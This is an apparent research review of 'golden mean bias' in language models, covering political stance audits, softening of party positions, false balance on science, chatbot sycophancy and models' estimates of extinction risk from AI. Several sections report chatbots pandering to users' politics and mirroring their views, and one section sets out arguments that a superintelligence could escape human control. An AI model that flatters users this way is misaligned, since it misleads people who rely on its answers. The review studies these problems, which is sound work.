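Only GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on most issues. These texts do not necessarily take a middle position, because the neutral class also covers texts that only describe an issue or are unclear. The classifier has no separate class for compromises, so it might count a text that recommended half of a proposed tax as neutral or as mostly in favour.

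To place the models among the parties, the researchers scored each text from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against), left out refusals, and averaged each model's scores on each issue. An average near zero is even weaker evidence of moderation than a neutral text, because opposed texts cancel out. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against. Its average of −0.46 looks like mild opposition, but two thirds of the texts took a side, and 31 mentioned only one side's arguments.

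The "neutral" requests were not very neutral either. The researchers' example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is close to asking for a supportive text. This may be why neither class of critical text made up half of the texts on any issue, even though the proposals included leaving the EU and leaving NATO. The researchers accept that the wording and choice of proposals could have contributed.

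The wording may also explain why the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender but also +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal the most conservative parties support. A model that writes in favour of whatever the request proposes will support both left-wing and right-wing proposals. Its overall position will then fall between those of the parties even if none of its texts are moderate, much as inconsistent answers to a questionnaire can look like centrism.

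#### How far each model is from each party

The voting guides record each party's position as +2, +1, −1 or −2, with no neutral option. For each of the 97 proposals, the researchers measured the gap between each model's average and the party's position, and averaged the gaps. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model.

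On this measure, a model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every issue, and its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. The distance would be 1 from a party that always answered "agree" or "disagree", and 2 from a party that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". Two parties on the same side of every issue could therefore differ by a full point in their distance from the model, more than twice the widest gap in the study for any one model. So GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, both at 1.52, may partly reflect how mildly those parties answered.

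Grok differed from the other models on particular issues. It averaged +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, against −0.03 for the other five. It was also more favourable to life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against +0.36) and to banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36 against +0.54). Yet Grok was also closest on average to the Social Democrats, though the right-wing Moderates were only about 0.002 further away. Classifying models by their nearest party would therefore put Grok in the middle too, so that measure can't show that the other models are moderate. The evidence better supports the claim that no model clearly favoured one party.

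### Why an earlier audit found strong stances

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They extracted 212 issues and 3,916 writing tasks from real conversations with chatbots, then tested ten models in English on a sample of 1,000 tasks. Every model took a consistent stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212, and its stance was positive or negative on 111 of those.

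Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a stance. Röttger and colleagues count neutrality as a stance, so the 180 issues on which GPT-4o-mini took a consistent stance include 69 on which it was consistently neutral, such as the ethics of abortion. By that definition, GPT took a consistent stance on 84 of the 107 Swedish issues, or 79%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 85%.

The two studies also used the same six classes and the same threshold of half the texts, which makes their results comparable for the three developers whose models appear in both. The table gives the share of issues on which each model mostly took one side and the share on which it was mostly neutral.

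| Developer's model | Took a side, *IssueBench* | Neutral, *IssueBench* | Took a side, Sweden | Neutral, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 52% | 33% | 7% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 45% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Grok | 45% | 37% | 47% | 8% |

The two studies' results conflict mainly on GPT, most likely because they tested different GPT models. Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in November 2024, while the Swedish study used the version that OpenAI offered for chat in 2026. The Swedish issues or writing tasks are a less likely explanation. If they had generally encouraged neutral texts, DeepSeek and Grok should also have been more neutral in the Swedish study, but they were much less neutral. Running the newer GPT model on the original English requests would show whether the change of model explains the conflict.

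The choice of issues explains less than one might expect. *IssueBench* includes 25 issues to do with crime or hateful ideology, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which almost everyone wants a firmly negative text. Even if GPT-4o-mini took a side on all 25, removing them would lower its rate of taking sides only from 52% to 46%. Many of the other issues are broad aims, such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", for which GPT-4o-mini wrote almost nothing but praise. The Swedish list includes more specific measures, such as raising the tax on petrol and diesel. This difference resembles Barmettler's contrast between models' progressive principles and their votes on actual laws, but it can't explain why only GPT turned neutral.

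The issues and prompts probably explain why the Swedish texts were so rarely critical. In *IssueBench*, the GPT, DeepSeek and Grok models were each mostly negative on 37 to 46 issues. The issues there are bare phrases such as "capitalism", which don't invite support the way "why Sweden should" does.

The studies also compared models with political parties in different ways. Röttger and colleagues matched 20 issues with votes on iSideWith, a website where visitors answer political questions, and compared the models with its Democratic and Republican users. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average 0.27 from the Democrats and 0.77 from the Republicans. This two-party comparison has no centre party that a model could be close to. Voters' average positions can also be close to zero, while a Swedish party's position on an issue cannot. A centre-left model could therefore look partisan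 in the American comparison and moderate in the Swedish one.

On 8 of the 20 American issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the ethics of the death penalty (−0.04), while all the models leaned against it by about half a point. A general pull towards the middle of public opinion would not produce this.

A neutral text can still be political. Most models were clearly negative about internet restrictions in China, but Qwen and DeepSeek, which Chinese companies developed, often gave neutral answers. They may have learned to be neutral on this topic because criticism was unwelcome, and a scale with "neutral" in the middle can't distinguish that from fairness.

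Neither study included a shifted-options test, but their material would be easy to adapt for one. For example, one Swedish proposal would raise the age limit for free dental care from 19 to 23. A tester could offer models limits of 19, 21 and 23, then of 21, 23 and 25.

### Softening what parties say

A voter may ask a model for a party's position rather than the model's own view. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well models report party positions for the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage about a party's position and reasons, then asked them to state the position briefly. Three smaller models judged the answers through a series of yes-or-no questions.

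The models passed about 98% of the impartiality checks on the German material. They almost never praised or criticised a party's view, and they seldom presented its reasoning as fact. They did worst on the check for softening the party's rhetoric, which between 9% and 17% of answers failed, depending on the judge. GPT failed it most often in Germany.

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) lost more of its original tone than any other party, and the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD) lost the least. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's result improved the most, so the models were apparently reacting to the party's name as well as its words. Peters and colleagues suggest that models pull political language towards a neutral register, so parties whose language is far from that register lose more of their tone.

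The Dutch results make that explanation less certain. In the Dutch test, the German pattern appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong. In the German test, answering in English made the differences between parties smaller. A fixed idea of neutral political language should have had more consistent effects.

The overall rate of softening is also hard to interpret. The models saw the parties' statements only after another model had rewritten them to a standard length, and this rewriting more than doubled the density of intensifying words such as "massive" and "radical". A model that cut these additions could fail the check while coming closer to what the party had written. The models were also asked for a brief answer, which left little room for rhetoric. Peters and colleagues found almost no link between how much a passage had grown and how often models softened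 it, so the comparison between parties is more reliable than the overall rate.

A model can soften a party's language without moving its position to the centre. A voter who reads a calm summary of an AfD policy can still learn exactly what the party wants, though perhaps not how strongly it feels. When the evidence was clear, the models scored about 97% on the whole test, which combined accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence.

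Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing for golden mean bias. The researchers gave the models two passages that attributed opposite positions to the same party. The right response was to point out the contradiction, and the judges checked whether the answer instead blended the two positions into a compromise. Scores fell to about 80%, the lowest in any condition. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models typically merged the passages into one position. For better-known German parties, GPT and Qwen often accepted whichever passage came first, while Claude mentioned both positions without fully covering either.

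Blending two contradictory reports into a position that neither contains is a clear error, since the question is what the party actually thinks. But the models did this mainly for parties they probably had little information about. This fits Bose's finding that a number in the prompt strongly affected only quantities the model had no information about. The models' behaviour here does not suggest that they would invent a compromise on a well-documented subject. The result for BSW also rests on only 17 of the 38 German proposals.

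### Questions with a known answer

Giving both sides equal standing on a settled question of fact is a mistake for a language model, as it is for a newspaper. Auditors can detect this mistake more easily than bias on a question of value, because they can compare the answer with the evidence.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and varied how sceptical the user sounded. An automated judge rated each of the 135,000 answers for false balance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ratings stayed near zero however much doubt the user expressed.

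Because that scale was too coarse to show small changes, Cheon also counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged or presented two equal sides. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, the rate of consensus phrases in Llama's answers nearly tripled, while hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Llama became more assertive instead of moving towards the middle. On vaccines, however, its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker with sceptical users.

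Mistral's answers barely changed in these single exchanges, but that doesn't necessarily mean it resists sceptical users. Probes of the models' internal activity distinguished sceptical from neutral users perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral largely failed to register the user's doubt, so a longer conversation might affect it differently.

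#### Conspiracy theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024, posing as a casually curious user. The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of answers to neutral questions and 78% of answers to leading ones, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" They were non-committal in 18% of answers to neutral questions and 14% of answers to leading ones. Like Llama on the climate, they pushed back slightly more when the user seemed to believe the false claim.

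The researchers also recorded "bothsidesing", which they define as presenting a conspiracy theory and verified information as equals. They found it especially in Grok's "Fun Mode", which produced jokey answers. In one reply about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, the chatbot concluded that the truth "remains elusive". All the chatbots gave unusual answers about the assassination of President Kennedy, often entertaining several theories without committing to one.

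Probably not all of these answers were falsely balanced. FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that some questions about the Kennedy assassination remain open. Some of their other examples are also debatable. In one reply, the model wrote that it had debunked the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, then listed websites that promoted the claim and noted the criticisms of each. Sending a user to those sites may be irresponsible, but the reply did not present the two accounts as equally well supported.

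#### Health advice

Health questions produced worse results. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic.

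The raters looked for false balance, but they also scored accuracy and completeness, so these figures don't show how often false balance occurred. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the main test was whether an answer could lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers also designed the questions to strain the chatbots, so ordinary health questions would probably produce fewer bad answers.

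The Star's *Don't believe everything chatbots tell you* (2026) reports that open-ended questions produced 40 highly problematic answers, out of about 49 in the whole audit. These questions typically asked for a list, while closed questions often had one correct answer. A request for a list may encourage false balance, because a chatbot that runs out of proven treatments can add unproven ones in the same format and confident tone. But a list can also contain plain errors, and the totals don't separate these from false balance.

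The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, which points to the large bodies of research in those fields. Tests on well-known controversies may therefore overstate how well chatbots handle obscure ones. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, so unlike GPT on Swedish politics, they did not avoid difficult subjects.

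#### Facts and values compared

Models seem to hedge less on settled facts than on questions of value. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 72% of the Swedish issues. In contrast, the chatbots in the conspiracy audit gave non-committal answers less than one time in five, and Cheon found almost no false balance on established science. The studies used different models and definitions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

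A model can also favour the middle on a factual question without false balance. If one user says that humans have caused all recent warming and another says they have caused none, a chatbot could reply that humans have probably caused about half. That answer doesn't present two sides, so an auditor who counted two-sided phrases would miss it. To catch the error, the auditor would have to ask for the figure and vary the claims that precede the question.

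## Whether conversation pulls users to the centre or agrees with them

A chatbot's answer can depend on what the user has already said, and the user's views can change in response. Some commentators expect chatbots to draw people with extreme views towards the centre, while others expect chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* published John Burn-Murdoch's analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used survey data on political beliefs to test how the most widely used chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left.

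The article also called chatbots "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams from earlier that month. Williams argues that social media took power away from experts, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion", in a passage that Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

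The strongest version of this argument holds even if chatbots are not moderate. Few people read research papers or know an economist they can question. A chatbot trained on much of what experts have written can explain their conclusions to anyone and answer objections for as long as the user raises them. The news site Hvylya reports that Williams compares this to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts and explain them to the public. Williams accepts that experts are often biased and wrong, and expects chatbots to change opinion only slightly.

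Some experiments suggest that chatbots can correct false beliefs. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But they note that in nearly all research of this kind, researchers instruct the chatbot to persuade.

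Moving people towards expert opinion also differs from moving them towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch describes the chatbots' influence as both moderating and "expert-aligned", but expert opinion is sometimes at one end of the range. For example, nearly all the economists in Koehler's study agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than regulation. If Williams is right, a chatbot should try to bring a doubter all the way to that view, whereas one with golden mean bias would stop halfway.

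### The formula behind the *Financial Times* result

James Rosen-Birch, in a critique for UnHerd (2026), explains that the users in Burn-Murdoch's analysis were language models playing members of the public. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final view as a weighted average, with 80% from the user's starting view and 20% from the chatbot's answer, so he did not measure changes in real people's views.

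Suppose views run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right. If a user at 9 gets an answer at 1, the user's new view under the formula is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. The table shows results for other weights, and for a chatbot that largely takes the user's side by answering at 6.

| Weight given to the answer | User's new view after an answer at 1 | User's new view after an answer at 6 |
|---|---|---|
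| 2% | 8.84 | 8.94 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 |

The user moves inward every time. The formula can make a user more extreme only if the answer is more extreme than the user's view, and the scale has little room beyond 9. Almost any chatbot would therefore appear to moderate hardliners, and the size of the effect depends on the weight the analyst chose. The same formula can move moderates outward. A user at 0 who gets an answer at −3 ends up at −0.6.

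Burn-Murdoch's analysis is still evidence that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than hardliners' views. The article reports that the result held even when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings, so Rosen-Birch's complaint that it ignored sycophancy is unfair. But the formula would produce movement towards the centre even from quite sycophantic answers, like those in the last column.

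Rosen-Birch's criticism of the 20% figure is stronger. Burn-Murdoch justified the figure with a study in *Science*, but that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and it did not find that users generally move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's view.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a better idea of realistic weights. They built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters and, for eight weeks, had it argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.49 points. If a typical participant was at 4 and the chatbot argued for 2, these shifts imply weights of about 2.5% and 25%. So 20% is plausible for a sustained attempt to persuade,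 but much too high for passing remarks.

The formula also implies that people furthest from the chatbot's position will move the most. Velez and colleagues did not find this. If anything, the open conversation had a smaller effect on people with stronger views.

### Evidence that chatbots side with the user

For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a language model play five political characters, from extreme liberal to extreme conservative, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters argued for their views without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and *AI Pandering* reports that the effect was strongest with the extreme characters.

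Real users would probably get less agreement. The model playing the user was told to win the chatbot over, and for one of the main measures it also judged whether it had succeeded. It may have counted polite concessions as agreement. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

The chatbots also accommodated the user's politics more on some factual questions than on others. After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT plainly said no to extreme conservative characters about 60% to 70% of the time, and to centrist and liberal ones more than 85% of the time. But it almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the character's politics.

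A chatbot can respond to who the user is as well as to what the user says. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on invented news stories connected to 450 policy dilemmas. Prompts could include a description of the user's political type (such as "Committed Conservatives"), the user's opinion, or both. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the answers from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

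All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the user's type. Most also shifted towards the user's stated opinion, but the models that responded most to type tended to respond least to opinion, and vice versa. Kimi K2.5's answers to right-wing and left-wing types differed by 15.8 points, but its answers shifted away from stated opinions, with a gap of 5.2 points. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 points for types and 10.3 for opinions. A sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's large response to the user's type.

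More information about the user did not always produce more agreement. When a prompt included both a type and an opinion, the shift was close to the larger of the shifts each produced alone, not their sum. Six models also shifted less for the most conservative type than for the next most conservative. These results come from single replies, and Fu and colleagues think a longer conversation could produce stronger sycophancy.

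In ordinary use, a chatbot often has to guess the user's politics. In research described in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, earlier conversation made models more likely to mirror users' political views only if it revealed something about those views. Users said the models had inferred their politics correctly about half the time.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by Princeton researchers from the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested this with real accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same political questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told which ones had used memory.

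With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The figures are preliminary, but they suggest sycophancy in real political use is much weaker than the conversations with invented characters imply. The audit measured only ChatGPT's answers, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

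### How a chatbot can do both

An answer can move towards the user and still be more moderate than they are. In one of the Princeton examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked how to vote for the Senate. The judges scored the answer at −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so personalising it for a Republican also moved it to the centre. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, memory moved the answer from 0 to −3.

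Bisbee and colleagues found a similar mixture in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants. They scored users and ChatGPT on their choice of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", from −1 for only liberal terms to 1 for only conservative ones. When one user scored a point higher than another, ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 higher. ChatGPT therefore followed the user's wording only about a third of the way, and a user who used only conservative terms would get an answer that scored about 0.3 on average. ChatGPT can also repeat a user's terms without endorsing the user's view.

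A shift towards the user could even result from golden mean bias. Suppose a user wants a carbon tax of $100 a tonne and mentions a colleague who wants none, and the chatbot recommends $50. If the user asks for $200 instead, a chatbot that splits the difference will recommend $100. A tester who varied only the user's view would record this as sycophancy. The tester could distinguish the two by also keeping the user's figure at $100 and raising the colleague's from $0 to $50. A purely sycophantic chatbot would not change its answer, while one that splits the difference would move from $50 to $75. None of these audits varied the opposing view in this way.

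The best evidence that people can converge while talking to a sycophantic chatbot is in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 people decisions such as how much to invest in shares, and asked which way each person was leaning. Participants then talked to a chatbot with a typical level of sycophancy, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without a chatbot.

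On average, 62% of the considerations that the typical chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. The chatbot still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chatbot. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned something useful from the conversations and allowed for the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

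These results don't show that chatbots move people towards the political centre. Most of the decisions were economic, and some had a correct answer, such as a taxpayer's total bill. If two groups both get closer to the correct figure, they also get closer to each other, even if neither started with an extreme-looking estimate.

### What happens to people's political views

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with deliberately sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their beliefs had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change to a one-sided presentation of facts. Even an answer milder than a user's own view can make that user more extreme by giving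 them new arguments, a possibility that an averaging formula leaves out.

Their research also included a chatbot with no instructions to agree or disagree, according to Tech Policy Press. This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing whether ordinary chatbots moderate political views. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect. The result supports neither prediction, but months of normal use may affect people differently from brief conversations on an assigned topic.

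*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots could reduce polarisation in two trials with representative American samples, but these chatbots had instructions to do so. Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in which AI summaries of historical events, written in reply to neutral questions, shifted readers' political opinions. This shows that a chatbot can influence people without trying to persuade them, but not that it moves them to the centre.

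Velez and colleagues followed people for the longest time, but their persuasive chatbot always argued against the user's existing view, and everyone in the comparison groups also used a chatbot. Their experiment therefore can't show the effect of ordinary use compared with no use. It does suggest that any effect may be small, because political conversations are uncommon. Even after they added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the users assigned to the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that, in one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting.

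No published experiment appears to have tested whether months of ordinary, non-persuasive chatbot use move people towards the political centre. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a long field experiment, also argues that nobody has adequately tested whether such use moderates people's views or mirrors them. An experiment would need a comparison group that did not use chatbots. It would also need to measure each person's distance from the midpoint, because the average opinion would not change if left-wing and right-wing users moved inward by the same amount.

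## How models answer questions about AI risk

People's estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from almost zero to almost 100%, so a model with golden mean bias could give many different answers in between. The bias is harder to study on this subject than on vaccines or Swiss referendums, because nobody can look up the right answer and the companies that build the models have a commercial interest in the subject.

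### A median estimate of 10%

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared with the researchers'. Each model also gave a range that it was 90% confident in, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the results.

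| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. A little of this difference comes from averaging, which smooths out each model's randomness, whereas each researcher answered only once. Judging by the reliability figures Kauk reports, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The researchers also answered three years earlier, when AI was much weaker, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

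Newer models agreed with each other more closely. The standard deviation of estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released from then on. The newer models' estimates were no higher, but more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher ones. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers, equivalent to about 12% compared with 10%. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it raised the top of the models' ranges. In 88% of answers, models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, rather than misuse, accidents or a race between competitors.

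### What people believe about the risk

People who expect catastrophe by default argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would seek resources for almost any goal. It would not have to hate people to use the matter in their bodies, or the land, energy and food they need, for something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes versions of this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The conclusion also depends on nobody finding a reliable way to give such a system safe goals. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better methods for doing this, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Someone could accept that conditional prediction and still think the overall risk is low.

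Roman Yampolskiy, another safety researcher, has given one of the most pessimistic estimates of the risk, 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but he also called such figures a "wild guess".

Others think the danger is remote or the question misguided. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers AI catastrophe much less likely than nuclear catastrophe. Three of the five experts asked in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, and that its inventors used it partly to attract funding. If that is right, asking how likely "AI" is to kill everyone is a badly formed question, and recording Bender's answer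 as 0% would misrepresent it. On a related issue, Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge AI's harms while leaving room for responsible use.

Experts may disagree partly because of what they have read. In Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or that people who are already worried seek them out. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts fall broadly into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If so, an estimate halfway between the groups might match the views of hardly any experts.

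Some people hold intermediate views for reasons that have nothing to do with being in the middle. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to test drugs. They therefore want a broad set of defences against AI's dangers, with more attention to how well society could withstand a failure. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of them compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

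Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. Their view is high on both axes rather than halfway along either. It depends partly on their claim that AI has improved much more on tasks with checkable results than on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Their view would be weakened if agents started writing good papers, but not if someone made a more extreme prediction of doom, even though that would shift the middle of the debate. An assistant could recommend the same view and still have golden mean bias, if its reason was that the view avoids both hype and panic.

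### Is 10% a middle position?

The middle position on AI risk depends on how one measures it. LeCun put the risk below 1% in 2023. If we treat his figure as exactly 1%, there are at least three midpoints between it and Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

| Method | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| Average the two percentages | 50% |
| Multiply them and take the square root (the geometric mean) | 10% |
| Do the same with the odds, 1 to 99 and 9,999 to 1 | 91% |

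The geometric mean matches the models' answer only by coincidence. If LeCun's figure were 0.1%, the geometric mean would be 3%. Anyone who looks for a midpoint after seeing the answer has a good chance of finding one. The models were not clearly in the middle of the surveyed researchers either, because the models' answer of 10% is twice the researchers' median but well below their mean.

Readers also disagree about whether 10% is a moderate figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, caused alarm in 2026 by saying publicly that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%. Axios explains that people inside an AI company can use a figure like this as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would accept the same risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, on the other hand, would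 find 10% complacent. With more than 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means over 800 million expected deaths, so even an estimate in the middle of the range people give could justify drastic action, such as a ban on superintelligence.

### Why the models agree

Models may just be repeating published figures. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This is a rough measure, because it would count a remark that researchers have not yet made AI safe and miss a model that used a published figure without mentioning its source.

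If the models had repeated the best-known answer to Kauk's exact question, they would have answered 5%, the median in the 2023 survey. But other published figures are close to 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord attributed about 10 percentage points of extinction risk this century to AI, and that leaders of AI companies have mentioned 10% to 25%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a lower figure, about 3 points. A model that blended these sources could easily arrive at 10%.

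Opper, a company that runs informal polls of AI models, told 49 models to build their own mathematical model of the risk and not to use anyone else's estimate. Their median estimate was 21%. This may mean that models normally give lower estimates because they rely on published figures, but Opper asked about catastrophic as well as existential risk, and that broader outcome should be more likely. Wording or answer options may also affect the estimates a great deal. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, three of five models chose a range of 26% to 50%. One of them, Kimi K2.5, lowered its estimate from 25% to 10% in a separate debate after other models argued that some people would probably survive even a severe disaster.

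Averaging would explain the narrow spread of the models' answers, because averages vary less than individual opinions. If each model's answer were the average of 25 independent opinions with a standard deviation of 23 points, the models' answers would have a standard deviation of 23/√25, or 4.6 points, the same as in Kauk's results. A model learns from far more than 25 authors, so averaging alone would produce even closer agreement, but differences in training data and methods presumably keep the models further apart. Averaging explains the figure of 10% less well, because the average of the researchers' answers is 16.2%. However, the people who write about AI risk are not a random sample of researchers, so their average may be different.

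The models also learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters. Shared mistakes are a useful sign of this common influence, because models that agree on a correct answer may each have reached it independently. In *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked several leading models whether Yudkowsky and a fellow pessimist, Nate Soares, think current models have interests that matter morally. Google's and OpenAI's models gave similar answers, which N8 Programs considers wrong, while Anthropic's model gave a different one. Kauk suggests that the models' risk estimates may have converged because newer models share more of their training data or because their developers use more similar methods.

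Kauk also suggests that capable models may know something about what they can do, and that this raises their estimates. The link with price is consistent with that idea but is only weak evidence for it, since a more capable model might simply remember more of what people have written.

A few of the models' explanations in Opper's polls sound like golden mean bias. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, one model wrote that 10% conveyed the gravity of the threat "without slipping into unsupported fatalism". This defends the number by its tone, although the model also argued that delays would give people time to react. When another poll asked whether superintelligence was 99% likely to kill everyone, Opper recorded a model saying that the "strongest reasonable position" was that AI is very dangerous but not almost certain to do so. Rejecting 99% is not a fallacy, since most of the surveyed researchers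 would reject it too.

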